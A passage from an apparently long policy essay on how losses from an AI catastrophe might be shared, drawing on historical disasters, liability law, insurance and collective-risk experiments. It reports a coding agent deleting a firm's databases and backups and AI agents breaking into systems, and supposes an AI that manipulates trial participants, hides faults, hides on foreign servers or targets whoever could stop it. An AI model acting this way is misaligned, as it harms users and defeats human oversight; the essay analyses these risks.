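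The pauses were also short. The two with stated lengths total 25 days, about a fifth of the four-month lead that Epoch AI estimated closed models had over open-weight ones. In the earlier example based on Tan's learning formula, 25 more days of safety research would lower the chance of disaster only from 20 to about 19 per cent. The formula could understate the benefit, because closing a known security hole may achieve much more than an average month of research. OpenAI also continued smaller-scale training during the summer and released GPT-6 Astra in September.

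Anthropic's restrictions in August came closest to matching OpenAI's, but they covered only some of its work. Meta launched Muse Code, a rival to OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding products, one day before news of its own incident appeared. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice, so the Hindustan Times is unfair to it in remarking that AI companies routinely call for slower development but never seem to follow through. However, no lasting joint slowdown had followed by late November.

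The events therefore fit a modest version of Tan's prediction, in which a small disaster interrupts one developer's work but does not end the race. They are also consistent with Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a race can continue after a warning. They are a poor test of the stronger claim that no warning shot could do more than that, because nothing in 2026 came close to the disasters Tan had in mind.

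OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar hacking abilities soon. If it is right, a pause by OpenAI can delay the danger from its own agents but cannot prevent similar incidents elsewhere. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in a major warning shot that might be the last. This is a personal opinion, and smaller incidents have continued since. But if the next serious failure is too large to contain, developers will have had only these cases to learn from.

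## How losses from earlier dangerous technologies were divided

Victims of the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 mostly lost data, privacy and working time. Older technologies have caused accidents that killed people, and medical and legal records show who suffered and who paid. The four cases below show what can determine how losses are divided, but they are too few and too different to show how often losses fall in any particular way.

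### An anthrax leak in the developer's own city

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a clogged filter had been removed from an exhaust vent and not replaced.

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) used interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and weather data to reconstruct the outbreak in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. Nearly all the patients they could place on a map had lived, worked or attended military classes in a narrow strip running 4 km from the laboratory to the city's southern edge. Livestock died up to 50 km away in the same direction.

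The wind's direction determined who was in danger. It blew along that strip for most of the day of the leak and rarely did so again that month. A wind from the south would probably have carried the spores over far more of the city.

Living a little further from the laboratory gave only limited protection, because the cloud widened as it thinned. Between 0.3 and 3 km from the laboratory, the calculated dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width fell by only a factor of four. At a ceramics factory almost 3 km away, between 1 and 2 per cent of the daytime workers caught anthrax. The government's list of the dead included five residents of the laboratory's own compound and five from the neighbouring army base.

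Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the leak. The people who died had most often fallen ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores, so a prompt warning would have given doctors time to treat many of them with antibiotics. The Russian government used the list to compensate families, but only after a 1992 law.

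The death toll is still disputed. Witnesses put it at about 105, and one article claimed as many as 1,000. Meselson and colleagues' count depends partly on a list compiled from KGB records, though graves and autopsies support most of it.

The 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak was close to a private loss for the Soviet Union, since its American rival lost nothing. But most of the dead were ordinary residents with no say over the laboratory, so a loss can be private to a country without doing much to deter the officials who take the risk. The outbreak stayed local because anthrax does not normally pass from person to person. Meselson and colleagues estimate that the laboratory released less than a gram of spores. An equally small leak of a contagious pathogen could have spread worldwide.

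### A nuclear test far from home

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports a yield of 15 megatons, compared with the 6 that planners had expected. Fallout landed on inhabited atolls, on American servicemen and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon.

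When the United States chose to test its nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, it largely decided in advance who would be near the danger. The American representative told the UN that the tests could not have succeeded with less danger anywhere else under American jurisdiction, according to *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). That may have been true of the total danger, but the choice of site moved the risk from Americans to the Marshallese.

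The developer also protected its own people first. *The Bravo Accident* reports that the task force, worried about the winds, ordered its ships 50 miles further out to sea before the explosion. Nobody moved the islanders until two or three days afterward.

The table compares the groups. A gray is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a dose of 4 or 5 gray to the whole body is often fatal without treatment. Doses to the thyroid, a gland in the neck, can be much higher without being fatal.

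| Group | Protection | Estimated dose |
|---|---|---|
| American servicemen on Rongerik (28) | Evacuation after the test | Significant, no figure given |
| People on Rongelap | Evacuation after two to three days | 52 gray to a one-year-old's thyroid |
| People on Utrik | Evacuation after two to three days | 6.8 gray to a one-year-old's thyroid |
| People on Ailuk | None | About half the thyroid dose on Utrik |
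| Crew of the Lucky Dragon (23) | No warning | 1.7 to 6.9 gray to the whole body |

*The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing* (Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2007) gives the thyroid figures, and *Management Considerations for Tooth Extraction in a 70-Year-Old Survivor* gives the doses for the Lucky Dragon's crew. American officials did not move Ailuk's people because they judged the effort "too great" for the likely health risk. The Lucky Dragon was 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep foreign observers away rather than to protect people. All its crew developed radiation sickness, and one man died within seven months.

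The long-term harm on the less contaminated islands is harder to establish. Takahashi and colleagues examined 3,709 people born before the test and found current or past thyroid cancer in 57 of them. The rate appeared to rise with the estimated dose, but the trend was not statistically significant and the individual dose estimates were rough.

Compensation depended heavily on who the victims were. Japan, an important American ally, received $2 million within a year. Marshall Islanders exposed to the fallout received nothing until the mid-1960s. A later agreement barred them from suing and set up a fund of $150 million, but the tribunal that administered it valued their claims at more than $2.3 billion. No claimant has received full payment, according to OHCHR. BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands* reports that the tribunal ran out of money in 2009.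 The United States says it has provided about $850 million in all.

Americans harmed by radiation did better than the Marshallese. RNZ (2023) reports that Congress started a domestic compensation programme with $100 million in 1990, kept adding money as claims came in, and has now paid out more than $2 billion. Unlike the Marshallese, these Americans could vote for members of Congress, which may explain part of the difference.

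Castle Bravo also shows how rivals can respond to a disaster that mainly harms outsiders. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within two months because they believed the United States was ahead and feared that the Soviet Union would use a moratorium to catch up and then break it. The Marshallese petitioned the UN in 1954 and 1956, but the United States carried out 49 more tests on their islands after the second petition. Public alarm over the fallout helped bring about a partial test ban in 1963, far too late for the people Castle Bravo had harmed.

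### Fallout on a neighbour

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in northern Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 released radioactive material for ten days. *Clinical Experiences with Radiation Induced Thyroid Cancer after Chernobyl* reports that the wind carried the material to Belarus and western Russia, and later to Scandinavia and parts of Western Europe. About 70 per cent of the radioactivity fell on Belarus.

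When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, Ukraine, Belarus and Russia all belonged to the Soviet Union, so most of the loss fell within the country that operated the plant. The contamination lasted for decades, but the Soviet Union broke up five years after the accident, and Belarus became a separate state with much of the contamination and no control over the plant.

The people closest to the Chernobyl reactor suffered the worst immediate harm. *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population after a Nuclear Accident* reports that 134 rescue workers developed acute radiation sickness and 28 of them died within four months. Plant workers had every reason to want the reactor to be safe, but the risk to them did not prevent the accident.

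Further from the Chernobyl plant, much of the harm fell on children. Radioactive iodine gets into cows' milk, and the thyroid absorbs the iodine when people drink it. In Belarus, new cases of childhood thyroid cancer rose from 0.5 to 30 per million a year between 1986 and 1996, according to *Pediatric Thyroid Cancer in Europe*, while in Ukraine they rose to 3.4 per million. Children who were under six at the time of the accident were three times as likely to develop the disease as those aged six to eleven.

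Officials could have prevented some of these cancers. Tablets of ordinary iodine fill the thyroid and stop it from absorbing radioactive iodine, but the authorities did not offer them to people in the contaminated areas or stop children from drinking contaminated milk. They did order the nearest city, Pripyat, to evacuate within hours, and extended the evacuation to 30 km from the plant by 2 May, according to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*. Good warning in one country or town can therefore change who bears the losses from windblown fallout.

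WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), which summarises the work of more than 100 scientists, attributes fewer than 50 deaths by mid-2005 directly to radiation from the accident and estimates that up to 4,000 people could eventually die. *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* (Baverstock and Williams, 2006) agrees that thyroid cancer had killed very few people, but argues that the focus on it diverted attention from other possible effects.

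Financial losses were much more widespread. Belarus spent more than $13 billion on Chernobyl between 1991 and 2003, and as many as 7 million people in the three countries received benefits, according to UN Chernobyl Forum text reproduced by GreenFacts. *Socio-economic consequences of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant disaster* estimates the total damage to Belarus from 1986 to 2015 at $235 billion. That estimate converts physical and social harm into money, so it depends on the method used much more than the spending figure does.

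### A stolen weapon that spread through shared software

Stafford and colleagues mention that criminals have stolen and used American cyberweapons, endangering Americans as well as people elsewhere. The best-known case is EternalBlue, a tool the National Security Agency used to break into computers running Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

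In May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted about a third of the health service's hospital trusts in England, although it did not specifically target any of them. Many victims could have avoided infection by installing the free repair, so the risk of infection depended more on whether computers were updated than on where they were.

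NotPetya followed in June. The American and British governments said the Russian military had launched it against Ukraine; Russia denied this. The attackers put the program into an update for Ukrainian accounting software. Once inside a company, it used EternalBlue and stolen passwords to spread through the network. The passwords let it into computers that already had Microsoft's patch, so one unpatched computer could endanger many patched ones.

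Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (*Wired*, 2018) cites a White House estimate of $10 billion in total damage. The victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. None was taking part in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine in any ordinary sense, but they used the same software as the target or were connected to its network.

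Maersk recovered partly by luck. The attack destroyed every copy of the records that controlled access to its network except one in Ghana, where a power cut had already disconnected the computer holding it.

### Famine after a nuclear war

None of these cases was a global disaster with survivors, and no modern disaster of that kind has reached the scale that AI researchers fear. The closest substitute is a simulation. *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, *Nature Food*, 2022) estimates how many people would starve after nuclear wars of different sizes, including in countries that were not bombed.

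Burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out, and it blocks sunlight for years. Xia and colleagues use a climate model to calculate the resulting changes in temperature, rainfall and light, and other models to estimate how the catch of sea fish and the harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would change. They apply these changes to each country's normal food supply, assuming that international trade stops and that people eat part of the grain that now feeds livestock. They then calculate how many people each country could keep alive on about 1,900 calories a day if everyone else got nothing.

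The table gives four of their six main scenarios.

| War | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | Deaths from hunger within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan, 500 still larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

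In every scenario, hunger kills many more people than the explosions do. The soot also spreads beyond the countries that fought, and the cooling does most damage in middle and high northern latitudes, where a slightly shorter summer can ruin a harvest. With 27 million tonnes of soot, food production falls by between 30 and 86 per cent in the United States, Russia, China and other northern nuclear powers, but by less than 10 per cent in India and Pakistan, which fought the war. These figures leave out the bombs' local damage to farms, roads and fuel supplies, so India and Pakistan would not necessarily be better off overall.

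Australia and New Zealand would fare best after a nuclear war. They are in the Southern Hemisphere, they grow far more food than their people eat, and Australia's wheat suffers little from cooler weather. Xia and colleagues point out that refugees would probably head there, which would reduce this advantage. A country that imports most of its food could starve even if its own climate hardly changed.

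How the losses are divided depends heavily on the assumption about trade. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade* (Rivers et al., 2024) finds that continued trade and a rapid switch to hardier crops and other foods could prevent much of the famine. Who starves would then depend on political choices as well as the climate.

Some scientists doubt that so much soot would rise high enough. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found little risk of global cooling, because most of the soot stayed low and rain removed it. Robock and other climate scientists replied that the simulated district contained too little fuel and that the simulation covered too short a time. A committee of the US National Academies reported in 2025 that large uncertainties remain at every step, from how much fuel cities contain to how farms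 would respond. The estimated death tolls are therefore much less certain than the reasons some countries would do better than others.

### Countries with no frontier AI developer

Most countries have no company at the front of the AI race. In that respect, they are more like the Marshall Islands in 1954 than the United States, which tested hydrogen bombs there that year. The argument that these countries would suffer more in an AI disaster is that they have weaker defences, depend on foreign systems, and have little influence over the risk.

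Some limited evidence suggests that poorer countries have weaker defences. In the 2026 incidents, no affected Indian organisation noticed that AI agents had entered its systems, even though India has a large software industry and a national cybersecurity agency. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), a largely African group, observe in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that African countries have teams that respond to computer incidents, but none hosted a dedicated AI safety institute. Neither fact shows how much more such countries would lose. Rich organisations also failed to notice intrusions, and an institute that evaluates AI models may be of little use during a blackout. Restricted access to defensive AI could widen the gap in defences.

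The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, warned that the concentration of AI research in a few Western countries and China could make the rest of the world more dependent on them. It also warned that if hospitals and banks everywhere relied on a few AI systems, one flaw could make many of them fail together. This forecast is reasonable, and NotPetya shows how such a failure could happen, but the report did not measure any country's exposure.

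For now, many poorer countries use less AI. The report's second edition, published in February 2026, says that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A country where few hospitals and power stations run on AI has less to lose when an AI service fails, just as Maersk's computer in Ghana escaped infection because it was disconnected. This protection shrinks as adoption grows, and it would not help against an engineered pandemic or a collapse in world trade, which would reach even countries that had never used the AI system responsible.

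The lack of influence is the best supported of the three parts. Segun and colleagues argue that African views have had little influence in international debates on AI safety. The developers and the governments with legal power over them are in a few countries, and no other government can order an American or Chinese company to delay a model. Other governments can refuse to buy the system, but that does not protect them from a disaster that starts elsewhere. The Marshallese were in a similar position, though they knew which tests to object to.

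### Hazards that respond to their victims

Unlike spores, fallout and soot, a misaligned AI might target whoever could stop it. That could reverse the pattern in the famine study, where a strong country far from the fighting does well. The AI might first attack a government with skilled cyber defenders and control over large data centres, because that government would be more of an obstacle than a poor country with neither. Distance would also protect New Zealand much less from a system that could reach it through undersea cables than from soot.

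An AI system might have reasons to go where resistance is weakest. Human hackers often enter a well-defended company through a careless supplier. An AI that needed computing power could similarly hide on servers in countries unlikely to detect it. Those countries might suffer early intrusions while stronger ones faced the more destructive attacks, and nobody has evidence about which group would lose more.

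NotPetya falls between the two kinds of hazard. People chose its first target, but the program could not distinguish a Ukrainian ministry from a Russian oil company. Disconnecting one computer saved Maersk's records because NotPetya did not search for another way in. A more capable system could distinguish between such targets and change its method when a defence worked.

The older cases are a better guide to AI failures that involve no intention to take control, such as a faulty update that shuts down payment systems in many countries. Losses from such failures would depend largely on who used the system, who had backups and who got a warning. A government without any frontier AI company can reduce its country's losses by keeping offline copies of essential records, maintaining manual controls for power and water, and asking developers to report failures that affect its citizens.

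## Who would pay under liability law and insurance

When an AI system causes damage, liability law determines how much of the loss victims can recover from the company responsible, and insurance spreads that company's share across many policyholders. Both work only if someone has enough money to pay.

### The most a company can lose

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the value of their shares but not their homes or other savings. If a court awards more than a company owns, the company goes bankrupt and the victims share what is left with its other creditors.

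Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). Suppose a firm of that value caused $5 trillion of damage. Even if it sold itself at that price and gave all the money to its victims, it would cover only 17 per cent of their losses. The victims, their insurers and governments would bear the remaining $4.1 trillion.

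The real share would be smaller, because a firm's valuation depends mostly on expected future profits. Few people would pay the old price for a firm that had just caused a catastrophe. If its value fell by three quarters, the firm could cover about 4 per cent.

Cash is a better guide to what a developer could pay quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. If its suppliers claimed that whole amount alongside victims who had lost $5 trillion, the cash would pay each claimant about two cents on the dollar. American bankruptcy law also ranks injured people behind secured creditors, such as lenders with a claim on specific assets. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* gives the example of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, which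 faced at least $40 trillion of potential claims.

This limit also weakens a firm's incentive to prevent a disaster. Suppose the $852 billion firm has a 1 per cent chance of causing the $5 trillion loss. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $8.5 billion. They would therefore expect to lose money on a $20 billion precaution that removed the risk, even though its benefit to society would far exceed its cost. A follower close to bankruptcy has even less reason to pay for it because it has little left to lose.

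### Charging for a disaster that nearly happened

In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make developers take account of damage they could never pay for. His first step is strict liability, under which even a careful developer pays for the harm its system causes. American courts already apply this rule to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Victims of AI must usually prove negligence instead, which means identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil notes in a summary of his research, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that not deploying the system doesn't count as such a precaution.

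Strict liability alone leaves the limit in place, so Weil adds punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. A more patient system with the same fault might have hidden the fault until it could do far more harm. The court would therefore make the company pay for the injuries and for the risk of the catastrophe that didn't happen.

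To make developers pay in advance for a $5 trillion catastrophe, courts would have to base the size of each award on how often near misses occur.

| Near misses for each catastrophe | Punitive damages in each near miss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5 billion |
| 100 | $50 billion |
| 10 | $500 billion |
| 2 | $2.5 trillion |

With 100 or more near misses, a large developer could pay and would have a strong reason to avoid the risk. With ten near misses, a single award would take most of the value of an $852 billion firm, and with two, it would exceed the firm's value. Extinction is much harder to price. If each of 8 billion lives counted as only $1 million, even 1,000 near misses would require an $8 trillion award for each near miss.

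Weil's third step is compulsory insurance, with cover that rises with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer, a more cautious decision-maker, before it trained or deployed the system. This does not depend on the developer expecting near misses. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer has little reason to demand safeguards against losses that its customer would never have to pay for.

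American law would have to change considerably. Courts now award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and none has based an award on a disaster that never occurred. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route.

Someone would also have to estimate the risk. If a jury decided that the break-in at Hugging Face had revealed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster, the punitive award would be $5 billion. At 1 in 100,000, it would be $50 million. Courts have no existing method for determining which estimate is more accurate.

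Weil concedes that developers might learn to eliminate small, visible failures without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore base the award on how much the precautions against the small harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. His proposal is weakest for a system that behaves well until it can take control, because such a system might produce no near misses. For that case, he accepts that governments may need to approve systems before release, as they do with medicines.

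This concession narrows Weil's dispute with the scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on others. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier objects that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers. Weil (2025) disputes this in *The Case for AI Liability*. He answers more generally that liability slows development only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want more caution.

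Liability does little to curb the race itself. Weil suggests that Meta's release of its Llama 3.1 model may have helped other firms catch up, which could lead the leading firms to rush out their own products. If a rushed product then hurt someone, the victim could sue its maker but could not plausibly sue Meta for adding to the competitive pressure.

### What insurers will cover

When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, with no upper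 limit, according to the same article.

The policies on sale would cover only a tiny fraction of such a loss. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, which is one hundred-thousandth of a $5 trillion loss. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. He has a commercial interest in stressing the shortage, but Anthropic's filing supports his claim.

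Insurers can pay for one house fire because most of their other customers don't have one at the same time, but a flaw in a widely used AI model could bring thousands of claims on the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) cites an executive at the broker Aon, who said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error. At $1 million each, those claims would total $10 billion.

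Some insurers are withdrawing cover for harm caused by AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A business with this exclusion would have to pay an injured customer itself. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected in October that exclusions would cause more disputes, and said it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere.

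Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported in August that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. Even so, a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Many policies are also written for attacks by an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS used access the firm had given it to delete the firm's production databases and backups in nine seconds. Because there was no attacker, an insurer could argue that such a policy did not apply.

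Several insurers are discussing exclusions for systemic events, in which one model harms many organisations at once, and some insurers already have such exclusions. Businesses can therefore insure against a contained incident much more easily than against a disaster that affects a whole industry.

Insurance can still make developers more careful. Insurers often run simulations to see how often a system makes mistakes before they cover it, which gives the developer an outside check and perhaps a reason to fix faults. But an insurer that sells a $50 million policy has no reason to investigate a trillion-dollar risk, because it would pay at most $50 million however large the losses were.

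### A pool in which competitors share the cost

Nuclear power faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Few American utilities would build reactors without affordable cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the act settled who would be liable, made insurance compulsory and provided government support for the largest losses.

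The present scheme has two layers. Since January 2024, the operator of a large plant has had to carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, at no more than about $25 million a year, plus a surcharge of up to 5 per cent for legal costs. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers would provide roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that unless Congress decides otherwise.

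Suppose an accident at a nuclear plant does $5 billion of damage to people outside the plant. The operator's insurer pays the first $500 million, and the industry pays the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. A company with a perfect safety record pays as much per reactor as the company that had the accident.

Price-Anderson therefore creates a shared loss by law. As in Tan's race, the contribution is the same whether an operator's own plant fails or a rival's does, so the contribution alone gives the operator little extra reason to take care. But an operator whose plant fails also loses the plant, which is a large private loss, and power companies are not competing for a winner-takes-all prize. The pool also gives each operator a financial interest in the other operators' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up a joint body to inspect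 each other's plants, although fear of public opposition and closures was probably a stronger motive than the pool.

The second layer has never had to pay, so the system has been tested only by small accidents. Its $16 billion would cover about 7 per cent of the estimated $235 billion in damage that Chernobyl did to Belarus. Europe's arrangements are smaller. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three tiers under the Paris Convention, with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together.

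Of the industries *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) examines, it considers civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI. Weil rejects a liability cap for AI like the one the Price-Anderson Act sets for nuclear power, because it would protect the industry from the losses he most wants developers to fear. He argues that a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, and that regulators at least know how to make a reactor safe.

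An AI pool would also have very few members. If six developers each pledged $50 billion, the total would be $300 billion, or 6 per cent of a $5 trillion loss. A disaster that led governments to ban the technology could bankrupt all six just as their contributions came due. The pool would be more useful after a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars, when it could pay victims even if the responsible firm had collapsed.

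### Which AI rules move the loss

Fines and compensation may both deter a developer, but only compensation reduces the victim's loss, because fines go to a government. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* describes a Michigan chatbot bill that includes both. Under the bill, a child could claim damages only after suffering actual harm, but the state could impose a penalty even if no child had been hurt.

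Most of the recent AI rules rely on duties and fines. Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $60 billion, the maximum is $1.8 billion, and victims receive none of it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

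Two other laws do affect who bears a loss. California's AB 316 prevents a company from defending itself in a lawsuit by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, lets people claim, without proving negligence, for injury, property damage and lost data caused by defective software. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company such as Hugging Face could not.

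The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable if a system killed 100 people, seriously disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage. Victims could collect their full damages from any developer that had contributed to the model, and that developer could then recover a share from the others. A firm that released an open-weight model would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if another firm had modified the model. Businesses that only used the system would not be liable. The bill does not include the punitive damages or compulsory insurance that Weil proposes, and most of the near misses he describes would be too small to meet its thresholds.

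Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, uses similar thresholds to protect developers. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that a developer would be protected if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. If a system built by a careless but not reckless developer killed 150 people, the developer would owe their families full compensation under the model bill but might owe them nothing under the Illinois bill.

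| Rule | Status | What the developer may owe | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Law | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Public budget |
| California SB 53 | Law | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation | State |
| California AB 316 | Law | Damages under existing law, with one defence removed | Victims |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Law | Compensation for harm from defective products | Individual victims |
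| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Model bill | Full damages, plus civil penalties | Victims; state |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Bill | Possibly nothing after a catastrophe | Nobody |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing | Nobody |

The White House accord of September 2026 gives victims no right to payment, but it could affect directors' insurance. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer might refuse to cover directors against personal lawsuits if staff had reported a safety problem internally under the accord. Directors would then have more to lose by ignoring a warning, but they would also have a reason to discourage staff from writing one down.

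### Before and after a disaster

After a survivable disaster, courts can make the developer compensate victims until its money runs out. Insurance and an industry pool can add more, and governments can pay the rest from taxes, so citizens would bear much of the cost. Victims abroad are in a weaker position because, as Weil notes, a judgment may be impossible to enforce if the developer has few assets in the country where the harm occurred. He recommends treaties under which countries enforce each other's awards.

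Liability can also deter a company before it causes harm, if the company expects courts to act while it still has something to lose. A developer that expects to win decisive power within months may not fear a lawsuit that takes ten years. Governments are even harder to deter, because sovereign immunity generally protects them from lawsuits and officials respond more to politics than to damages. If only one country imposes strict liability, its developers may move abroad or fall behind foreign rivals.

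Nobody could pay or collect compensation after extinction. Weil's punitive damages and compulsory insurance could still reduce the risk of extinction, as Tan's forfeiture could, because each can cost the developer money beforehand.

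## How people act and what they believe when a loss is shared

Courts and insurers could not compensate anyone after the worst disasters, so restraint in an AI race depends heavily on how competitors respond to the prospect of a shared loss. Experimenters have tested such responses with small sums of money, and AI specialists have acted out whole races as role-playing games. Most surveys and public statements show that people think AI is dangerous, but not that they think the danger would reach every competitor.

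### Games in which everyone can lose

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with groups of six, in which each person started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group. An equal share of the target was €20, half of each player's money.

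| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Expected payoff from giving nothing in a group that fails | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | None of 10 |

When the risk was 10 per cent, players did better on average by letting the group fail, and at 50 per cent they did no worse, so failures at those two levels do not show that people ignore a shared loss. At 90 per cent, each player could expect five times as much from reaching the target with equal shares as from giving nothing and failing, yet half the groups fell short.

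This could happen even if every player acted sensibly. One player could contribute at most €40, so the best reply was to give nothing if the others gave nothing, and to give one's share if the others gave theirs. The game is therefore close to a stag hunt, as is an AI race in which both sides can wait.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that fear of crossing a known danger line made cooperation almost certain, even when players were unsure how bad the consequences would be. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the line was. This result is discouraging for AI developers, who don't know how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. It also suggests that learning where the danger begins could encourage restraint more than learning how bad a disaster would be.

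Communication helps groups avoid a shared loss. In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011), 240 students played a version of the game with a 50 per cent risk of loss. Groups whose members started with unequal sums succeeded less often, but success rose sharply when players could announce what they intended to give. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar benefit even in culturally mixed groups. Messages didn't affect committed free riders, but they helped cooperative players keep giving after the group had fallen behind.

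Delay, by contrast, makes cooperation less likely. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a later experiment with the same €120 target and a reward for success. Seven of ten groups reached the target when the reward was due the next day, and four of ten when it was due seven weeks later. None of the 11 groups succeeded when the reward was planting oak trees, which would mostly benefit future generations. This fits the worry that people will do little about a loss of influence that takes decades.

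### When some players have less to lose

In those games, every member of a group faced the same risk. In *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2025) varied the risk within each group. They gave 164 people £10 each and put them in groups of four with a target of £24. If a group missed the target, two "resilient" members had a 50 per cent chance of losing what they had left, and two "vulnerable" members had a 90 per cent chance.

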